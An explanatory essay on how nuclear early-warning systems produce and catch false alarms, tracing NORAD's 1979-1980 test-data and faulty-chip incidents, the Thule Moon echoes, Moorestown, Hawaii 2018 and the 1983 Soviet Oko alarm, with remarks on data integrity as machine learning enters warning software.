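# Data integrity and false alarms in AI-assisted nuclear early warning

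## How a missile warning is made and judged

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches and judging, within minutes, whether they threaten a country. The satellites, radars, computers and command posts that do this are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. NORAD, a joint command that the United States and Canada set up in 1957, makes this judgment for North America. An early-warning system can give a false alarm, which is a warning of attack when no attack is under way, or it can miss a real attack. No country with such a system has come under nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. Some of those warnings began with test data or a faulty component, others with a real object or flash of heat that looked like a missile. Armed forces are now adding machine learning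 to the software that filters, combines and summarises warning data, and the same kinds of bad data can reach that software.

The US system is the easiest to follow because a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led Congress to investigate and to publish much of what it found. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the parts of the system fitted together. Much of that equipment has since gone, but the order of events in a warning is still roughly the same.

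### From the launch to the command post

Infrared satellites detect the intense heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. In 1980, the system compared each reading with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Once the motor burns out and the plume disappears, ground radars find the object in flight, track it and predict where it will land. Pave Paws radars would detect a missile fired from a submarine off the east or west coast within minutes. The older radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain would detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) coming over the Arctic several minutes later.

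Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles should confirm a warning. It helps because infrared sensors and radars tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight glinting off cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it leaves no radar track. Space debris falling out of orbit may look like a warhead on radar, but no satellite will have recorded a launch.

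Strictly requiring both sensors to confirm a launch makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor wrongly reports a launch on one occasion in a hundred and misses one real launch in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both sensors will wrongly report a launch together on only one occasion in 10,000. But about two real launches in a hundred will be missed by at least one sensor, and so go unconfirmed.

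Much depends on whether the two warning systems are independent. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas once called the chance of matching false alarms from two independent systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that gets government records declassified, published their study and noted that later analysts were less certain. One clear reason for doubt is that two sensors may work on different physical principles and still send their data through the same computers.

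In 1980, four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Nebraska post of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its standby in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four. For a submarine attack, NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis, so their duty officers had two separate displays to compare, as Hart and Goldwater described. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD. For an ICBM attack, the other posts therefore received satellite data directly, but received the radar data used to check it only after NORAD's computers had processed it.

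Those computers did several jobs, according to *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. One group processed and displayed the warning data, and another kept the catalogue of every satellite in orbit. A communications segment formatted and routed all messages in and out, which is why GAO judged it the most critical element of the system.

People worked alongside the machines at each stage. According to an Air Force officer's account from the mid-1980s in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites as soon as a launch appeared, and the Pave Paws operator passed on a personal level of confidence in the report. The officer wrote that nobody took significant action until a source other than the satellites had confirmed the sighting, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". Dual phenomenology,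 the practice of requiring this second source, was therefore a strong working rule that commanders could set aside.

### The conferences

When the data suggested a possible threat, or was merely ambiguous, the four posts began a formal conference. Around 1980 there were three levels.

A missile display conference joined the duty officers at the four posts. These conferences were routine, and staff also called them when moving or adjusting a sensor might produce odd readings. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If the commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed, with more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They tried to establish what the threat was and could order the first steps to protect forces, such as getting an airborne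 command post ready for take-off. The last level, the missile attack conference, brought in all senior personnel, including the president. No one had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

Officials can assess a missile warning within minutes. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the "fan" of places that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that he joined the conference call to assess the threat one minute after it began. The call ended after five minutes, once the predicted impacts turned out to be in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil.

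More is publicly known about the current equipment than about the current procedures. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the Space-Based Infrared System, a newer family of satellites backed by radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. The Space Force plans to replace the system's six satellites with four of a new type and add two more to watch the far north. US Strategic Command now has Strategic Air Command's former role.

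The best public evidence on procedures is a Strategic Command instruction from 2011. Hayes (2026) obtained a redacted copy and analysed it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction still includes dual phenomenology. Its National Event and National Threat conferences appear, from their names, to be successors to the display and threat assessment conferences, but the names are weak evidence of who joins them or what they can order. Hayes warns that a later instruction may have replaced this one. Canada still takes part. In testimony carried by openparliament.ca, a Canadian general described Canadians working the consoles beside Americans at NORAD and a military headquarters in Canada joining the conferences.

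### How much time there is

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive, found that US missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch them. Satellites give nearly the full half-hour of warning, which leaves about 20 minutes for assessment and decision. A naval officer briefing a government advisory committee in the early 1970s gave the same figure. Planners around 1960 described the Arctic radars as giving only 15 minutes of warning on their own, which would leave about eight minutes. Waiting for radar confirmation of an ICBM attack may therefore use up more than half of the time for assessment and decision.

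These time estimates are rough, and insiders disagreed about how long each step would take. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, check and carry out an order. Bruce Blair, who had served on such a crew in the early 1970s, estimated three minutes at most.

A submarine can fire from much closer. In a false alarm in October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning to report that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A 1981 Pentagon study allowed three and a half minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and strikes on the command system. It found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the warning, reach a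 decision and send the order in that time.

The danger to the command posts explains why forces react before anyone is sure. Hart and Goldwater defended sending bomber crews to their aircraft on early indications, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost, while crews that had started their engines could shut them down again. The US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters describes a president who hears about the military, diplomatic and legal implications of using nuclear weapons, weighs the advice of senior officials and perhaps consults allies. That may be a fair picture of a crisis that builds over days, but those steps are hard to fit into eight minutes.

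### False alarms, missed attacks and launch on warning

A detector reports a launch when a signal passes some threshold of strength or likeness to a known missile. If operators lower the threshold, the detector picks up more faint or unusual launches, but it also mistakes more fires, reflections and falling debris for missiles. Raising the threshold reduces these false reports but increases the chance of missing a real launch. No setting eliminates both errors. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". According to the 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, the relationship between the two errors is adjustable, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Better sensors can reduce both errors at once, but someone still has to set the threshold.

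The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, US commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning. They want reports as fast as possible and accept that more will be false, since a soldier who takes cover unnecessarily loses a few minutes. In peacetime, an operator in this theatre system must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one.

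Warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland has to meet a different standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) quotes the official requirement, which begins with "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely". Hayes thinks designing a system around unambiguous information is misleading, perhaps delusional, because real information usually arrives degraded. He also points out that the theatre and homeland systems use the same satellites and ground station. A data fault in this shared equipment could affect both systems, even though they differ in how much error they can tolerate.

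A false alarm of an attack on the homeland is so dangerous because of launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The argument for this option is that ICBMs sit in fixed silos, which an enemy can target. If the missiles can launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, the warheads will hit empty silos, so the enemy has less reason to strike first. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued around 1970 that the capability would make a Soviet attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The US war plan included such an option from October 1979.

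The National Security Archive has collected many objections from inside the government. As early as 1960, planners at the National Security Council noted that bombers can be called back and missiles cannot, and judged it essential never to fire missiles on a false warning. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said the policy would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Odom wrote in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough", a few weeks before simulated data at NORAD produced a false picture of a mass attack. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes, but objected to a policy that required it.

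Both camps accepted that warnings can be false. They differed over whether deterrence was worth the risk, and some officials hoped to deter an attack without committing to launch on warning. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners unsure. However, to keep an adversary guessing, the warning staff, communications and missile crews must all be ready to act in time, and they will be just as ready during a false alarm. If a country plans to absorb an attack before answering it, an error that takes ten minutes to clear up wastes some fuel and alarms bomber crews. Under launch on warning, those ten minutes may be all the time the president has to decide.

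Russia's system is broadly similar in design. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes both countries as running vast, ageing networks of ground, space and airborne stations under a single decision-maker. The evidence on Russian launch policy is weaker. Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems too poor for a quick launch. Blair argued that launch on warning became central as those systems improved, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has disputed that the Soviet Union ever had such a posture. The Archive's editors read President Putin's remarks in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia now has a launch-on-warning posture. Much less is public about China, and it is unclear how Chinese officers would judge a warning. Saltini and colleagues call China's NC3 much simpler, and note that China can adopt new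 technology quickly because it has no Cold War hardware to refit.

### Two sources of error

False warnings come from two sources, which call for different remedies. Some start with false data created inside the system, when a computer, a communications link or a test file produces numbers that match nothing a sensor detected. A simulated attack caused a false warning this way in November 1979, as did a faulty chip in June 1980. Others start with a sensor detecting something real, which a machine or a person then misreads. In the October 1979 alarm that woke Odom, the radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Hart and Goldwater also distinguished "actual pickup by warning sensors" from random failures in hardware and software.

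How a duty officer can catch a false alarm depends on its source. When the false data arises downstream of the sensors, the sensors' own feeds show nothing unusual, and an officer who can see them will notice the mismatch. When the false alarm comes from a real signal, the direct feed and the processed display agree, and both are misleading. Correcting the mistake then requires a different kind of sensor or knowledge of what else is in the sky.

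Two terms help describe internal errors. Data integrity means that data is what it is labelled as, and that nobody and nothing has altered, mixed or mislabelled it on the way. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. A simulated missile track can be valid data in an exercise, but it becomes dangerous when it loses the label that marks it as simulated. By contrast, a signal with intact integrity and complete provenance can still be misread.

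Both kinds of error reach commanders through decision-support software, which filters, ranks, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Saltini and colleagues describe its purpose as combining sensor data, intelligence reports and live communications into one coherent picture. A commander with only minutes to decide needs such a picture. But a summary can leave out details that would expose an error, such as a silent satellite feed or a track that came from an exercise, unless its designers keep those details visible.

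## Test data and computer faults that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario, a set of simulated launches that engineers were using to try out software. NORAD was still developing a new computer system, called 427M, and did some of that work on the machines that handled live warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for "lack of funds", as they told Senator Hart that December. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers on the alarms of 1979 and 1980, includes the record of that briefing.

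### What happened on 9 November

The fullest official account is a top-secret memo from Harold Brown, the defense secretary, to President Carter. Within two weeks, Odom forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack on their display was simulated. The computers had also relayed it automatically, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD began the checks for a mass raid, and an officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

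The screens showed 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count, and Brown wrote that more than 200 of them appeared as submarine missiles already in flight. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw the same picture as NORAD at the same moment. But both also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds their officers had noticed inconsistencies with a real attack. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The coastal radars were also working and showed none of the submarine missiles. Officers at NORAD began to notice the same inconsistencies after about a minute.

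Brown told Carter that the conference had conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data reached the live system for three minutes, and that eight minutes passed before NORAD stated its confidence that no attack was under way. Both accounts may be right, because officers could have agreed that the warning was false before NORAD formally said so.

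By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The national emergency airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also left Andrews Air Force Base, with neither the president nor the defense secretary on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no US nuclear force went to a higher state of alert.

Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives a different account, in which bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". Brown's version is more credible. He had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but he admitted in his memo that the fighters and the command post had taken off and that the procedures for launching them needed work. Bomber crews did start their engines during the alarms of June 1980, and later writers may have confused the two episodes.

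### The wrong tape?

Most retellings blame one person. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, repeated the story in his memoirs. UPI (2019) describes the event as a drill that NORAD's systems registered as a real attack.

The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. In its account, software simulating a Soviet attack was already running as a legitimate test of the 427M computers, and the simulation was then "inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. A tape does seem to have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake. But the official papers do not support the claim that an officer picked up the wrong tape.

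The sources are less clear about how the test data entered the main system. Brown's remedy was to forbid anyone to connect the test computer to that system without warning and coordination, which suggests that such a connection let the data through. GAO wrote only that someone had "inadvertently fed" the test scenario into the online computers. In *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a later article from the Space Force base that supports Cheyenne Mountain, Smith wrote that the testers planned to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system instead. Smith also wrote that commanders notified the president and that Soviet forces raised their readiness. Neither claim fits the records from 1979, so Smith's account of the cause deserves some caution as well.

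NORAD never settled what caused the failure. Four months after the alarm, its commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether it was "human error, computer error, or combination of both", and NORAD acknowledged that it could not reproduce the precise failure. Whatever the cause, simulated missiles could reach the live display because testing and live warning shared equipment, and nothing on the screen marked the missiles as simulated.

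### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about the November alarm may describe a different night. Gates recalled Brzezinski telling him that Odom had phoned at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. He had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour.

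Gates's account ends with the exercise tape, and the National Security Archive's 2012 collection and Inter Press Service both date the call to 9 November. But the hour given for the call doesn't fit that date. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the standard history of these alarms, puts the November alarm in mid-morning. It would also have been hard to fit three calls, with waits between them, into an alarm that began to look false after a minute.

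The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits better. It began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and lasted about half an hour. A fault turned zeros into 2s, so the screens showed figures such as 220 and 2,020, and 2,200 is the kind of number it would have produced. In a note that the National Security Archive quotes, Odom wrote of that night's conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

The match is imperfect, because the same fault could not have produced Gates's figure of 250, and the official chronologies do not record 2,200 on either date. The October 1979 alarm had also woken Odom, but it involved a single missile. Gates was retelling someone else's memory years later, and the story may combine several nights. If most of it happened in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over data that duty officers at the command posts already did not believe.

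### Test data again in March 1980

Brown assured Carter in November that the new rule about connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents.

On 5 March, engineers were testing a new Pave Paws radar in the west that was not yet in service. Two simulations ran without trouble. During a third, the radar's computer matched one simulated target to a real one and passed it to NORAD, which opened a missile display conference a minute later.

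The test on 6 March was larger and involved an early-warning satellite, its ground station in Australia, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The organisers had given everyone 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone line open to all the participants. Even so, a switch in Australia was in the wrong position and the station sent out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator there. In a memo written the same day, the Pentagon's head of research blamed a mistaken order from the controlling station at Buckley.

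No forces moved on either day. The precautions did not keep the test data out, but the people watching the screens knew a test was going on, unlike those watching in November.

### A fault in the line check

The next false alarms began with a different kind of test data. NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Hart and Goldwater explain that this message had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A communications multiplexer, essentially a small computer, assembled the message after NORAD's main computers had finished their analysis.

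In May and June 1980 a chip in the multiplexer failed intermittently and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A very small fault can do this because 0 and 2 differ by a single digit in binary. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared at random in different parts of the message and at different command posts.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, explains that data reached NORAD's own screen by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts, so when they telephoned about an attack, its officers could not see the data they were being asked about.

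The problem first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the standby post in Maryland showed a different number. Nobody acted on these readings, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

### 3 June 1980

Six days later the fault lasted much longer. The sequence below combines the account of Hart and Goldwater with Brown's.

| Time from the first false display | What happened |
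|---|---|
| Start (2.26 a.m. in Washington) | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles |
| 18 seconds | The count rises, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | Its screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
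| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 32 minutes | A threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that people at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. They concluded this because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the data differed significantly from one command post to another.

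The crews started their engines anyway, because Strategic Air Command's duty officer had standing instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack. The command later changed these instructions. The first burst of false missiles soon vanished from the display, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Meanwhile, the national airborne command post had begun to taxi. According to a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens by the time the plane was in position for take-off, and the Pentagon's senior watch officer kept it on the ground.

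Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But calling a conference automatically triggered other actions, and the Pacific Command launched its own airborne command post in response. NORAD had already judged the warning false by then, but the aircraft stayed up for several hours. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported indications of submarine missiles during the conference. If the alarm had been less obviously absurd, officers might have mistaken this small error for independent confirmation.

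### 6 June 1980

NORAD then looked for the fault on the system that was still sending out live warnings. Technicians installed a software trap to catch any repeat of the false message and returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the other posts showed different numbers, and bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started their engines. The trap was meant to recognise the error and stop it from spreading, but it did not do so at once.

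The response was faster this time. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference within about two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The bomber alert ended 17 minutes after the first false number appeared.

Official sources disagree about what level of conference the alarm reached. GAO lists 6 June among the threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater count only four such conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of them on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, says that officers contained the alarm below that level. Brown's memo of 7 June and NORAD's chronology mention only a missile display conference. GAO was writing almost a year later, so its list is probably mistaken.

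The diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip is fairly secure. An outside contractor working with NORAD's engineers concluded that the chip had caused both alarms, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The faulty chip was also only part of the cause. It could produce a convincing number of missiles because the routine message looked like an attack warning and, as GAO pointed out, the software did too little to check outgoing messages.

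### Moorestown and Hawaii

In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the false data conflicted with sensors that showed nothing. At Moorestown, New Jersey, on 28 October 1962, the last day of the acute phase of the Cuban missile crisis, the test data coincided with a real object on radar. The United States had turned a radar there towards Cuba to watch for missile launches. As Sagan reconstructs the incident, operators were running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and reported to NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida, near Tampa.

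NORAD had very little time to act on the report, and learned that it was false when the predicted moment of impact passed and nothing exploded. The test tape happened to simulate the attack that people feared that week, and a satellite produced a real radar return at the same time. No second sensor covered the same path, so an officer had little other evidence to check the report against.

On 13 January 2018, a drill in Hawaii led to a false missile alert, with no missile data involved. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced exercise at a change of shift, playing staff a recorded message supposedly from the US military's Pacific Command. The Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the recording included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill", which came from the script for a real alert. One officer heard "this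 is not a drill" but missed "exercise", and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state.

The agency confirmed with Pacific Command within minutes that there was no missile, but it had no false-alarm message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The Hawaiian system was only partly comparable to NORAD's, because it alerted the public and had no part in deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons. But the mistake was similar. Staff sent exercise material through a live channel, and its label was too unclear to stop someone acting on it. Unlike the officers in 1979, the public had no satellite feed to check.

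### How near to disaster?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to unleashing nuclear war during the June alarms, because people had evaluated the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. They added that many more decisions were needed after engines were started before an attack could take place. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

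These two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a diplomatic crisis can begin well before anyone is close to a decision to launch. However, GAO gives little support for its phrase, since the passage it refers to lists the alarms without describing any crisis. The closest recorded event to a crisis came after the November alarm, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the president. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, thought the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and complained of "complacency" in the handling of false alerts. The US reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate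 and unacceptable".

Administration officials took reassurance from the view that computers did not make the decisions. In a memo to the secretary of state, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Reginald Bartholomew (1980), a senior State Department official, compared NORAD's computer to a burglar alarm. He wrote that it had no direct part in a decision to retaliate, so there was no serious risk of a mistaken launch. He also wrote that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 32 minutes in Brown's account of 3 June.

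Brown found the November alarm reassuring on the whole, because people with conflicting information and very little time had reached the right answer. By 7 June he considered the situation "very serious". He could blame the November alarm on bad test procedures, but the latest alarms had come from the equipment, which weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. He still trusted the people involved, and in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on false data.

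Sagan disputes that trust. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the alarms were survivable partly because of their timing. If they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis in relations, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip, or a person with the wrong tape, let officials avoid asking why the organisation had built a system in which such small errors could spread so far. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, added that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack had weakened once launching under attack became part of the war plan.

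In June 1980, reporters also raised the possibility that Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, which would appear to confirm the false warning. A US defense official would not rule this out and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He did so partly to head off critics of the administration. But he also wanted forces that could survive an attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

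The record supports Hart and Goldwater on what happened. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, and no bomber took off. The record gives much weaker support to Brown's claim that there was no chance of anything worse. The officers handled the June 1980 fault well, but it was unusually easy to spot because it showed missiles that had landed without exploding and gave different numbers to different posts. Their success is poor evidence of how they would have handled false data that looked more like a real attack.

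### If the displays had agreed

The earlier false alarm, in November 1979, was harder to recognise than those in June. The test scenario depicted a plausible war, which *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several command posts at once, so officers who telephoned each other to compare screens would have found that they matched. Of the three clues that exposed the June alarms, only the absence of sensor detections was clearly available. That was enough because the false data had entered at NORAD, downstream of the direct sensor feeds.

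If the November 1979 test data had entered the system further upstream, the direct feeds could have carried the same false attack. Something close to this happened on 6 March 1980, when the ground station in Australia sent out simulated satellite data as real. An officer comparing the direct satellite feed with NORAD's analysis could have found that they agreed and reasonably but wrongly concluded that one confirmed the other. The advance notice and the open telephone line made up for the lost check that day, but in November nobody outside the test had been warned.

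The radars should still have exposed a false satellite report, but they were a limited check on reports of an ICBM attack because the command posts outside Colorado had no direct feed from the Arctic radars, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). A test scenario can also include false radar tracks. Smith's account of November describes simulated launch messages from both satellites and radars. If such a scenario had entered as sensor data, two parts of the same simulation would have satisfied the rule requiring two kinds of sensor.

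Officers would then have had to telephone the radar sites and ask what the equipment there showed. That would probably have exposed the mistake, if the sites answered promptly and the simulation had not reached their screens too. Meanwhile, bomber crews would have started their engines, as they did in June on much weaker evidence, and a missile attack conference would have been far more likely. No one can know what a president would have decided. People would probably have hesitated to believe in a surprise attack during a quiet week, but the same warning during the Cuban crisis would have matched what they expected.

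Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, that the officers on duty on 3 June might have been unable to deal with a real attack that followed the false data. They noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data was false. An officer who has just seen a false report of 220 missiles has good reason to distrust the next warning. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists might help but doubted that anyone could write one for every such case.

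## Real signals that sensors and people misread

Calling a radar station can expose a simulated missile, because the station's own screens show nothing. A call helps less when the radar has detected a real object and its computer has wrongly classified that object as a missile. The United States had this problem within days of switching on its first large missile-warning radar.

### Moonrise over Greenland

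The radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Its four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, sent out two flat fans of pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer could estimate the missile's path and where it would land from the crossings. On 5 October something crossed the lower fan, and NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

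The radar had detected echoes from the Moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radar's pulses travelled 240,000 miles to the Moon and returned after 2.6 seconds. A radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo, so an echo that arrives after the radar has sent newer pulses can look like the reflection of something much closer.

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history of the radar network, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. The Moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower radar fan to the upper one, far longer than a missile would. The Air Force had required the network to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody had considered the Moon. Thule still lacked the tracking radar that the planners wanted for reducing false alarms. Limited funds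 had delayed that radar, which was finished the following July.

It is unclear how worried people were. Time describes a "frantic flap", with bombers poised on runways until Brainerd Holmes of RCA, which built the radars, heard the signals described over the telephone and realised what they were. In Ray's version, NORAD simply dismissed the alarm. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the system gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent and that accounts of the reaction range from calm to panic. None of the three gives the time the staff took to be sure.

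Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other problems followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference that looked like missiles. Then satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans as a missile would, began setting off alarms. Engineers dealt with each problem only after it had caused false alarms.

### A falling rocket and a training launch

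The Mt. Hebo radar in Oregon scanned for submarine-launched missiles. On 3 October 1979 it detected a falling rocket body, and the system calculated a launch and a point of impact from the object's path. This was the false launch report that woke Odom. Hart and Goldwater's one sentence on the incident explains the cause but not how officers ruled out an attack or how long that took. The obvious checks were the infrared satellites, which should have detected no launch, and NORAD's catalogue of objects in orbit.

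The Kuril Islands alarm of 15 March 1980 began with a real launch. Soviet forces had fired four submarine-launched missiles as part of troop training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Small differences in speed and direction early in a missile's flight greatly change where it lands, so the computer could calculate only a wide "fan" of possible landing points. A second kind of sensor would have confirmed the launch without resolving the alarm. Only further tracking could narrow the fan, and it did so within the five minutes of Odom's conference call.

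### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

In the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of American missiles. To gain more time, the Soviet Union built Oko ("eye"), a group of satellites that monitored US missile fields for the heat of rocket motors and could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Oko went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer, spent most of his time refining Oko's software and also took regular shifts at the system's control centre near Moscow.

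Stanislav Petrov was in command at a Soviet early-warning center shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Tensions were high, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

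Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearly 32,000 kilometres up and viewed Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a grazing angle. The satellite's designers had chosen this angle so that reflected sunlight would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb much of it. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent far more light towards the sensor. High clouds made this worse because there was less air above them to absorb the light. As sunlight reflected off one cloud after another, the computer reported more launches.

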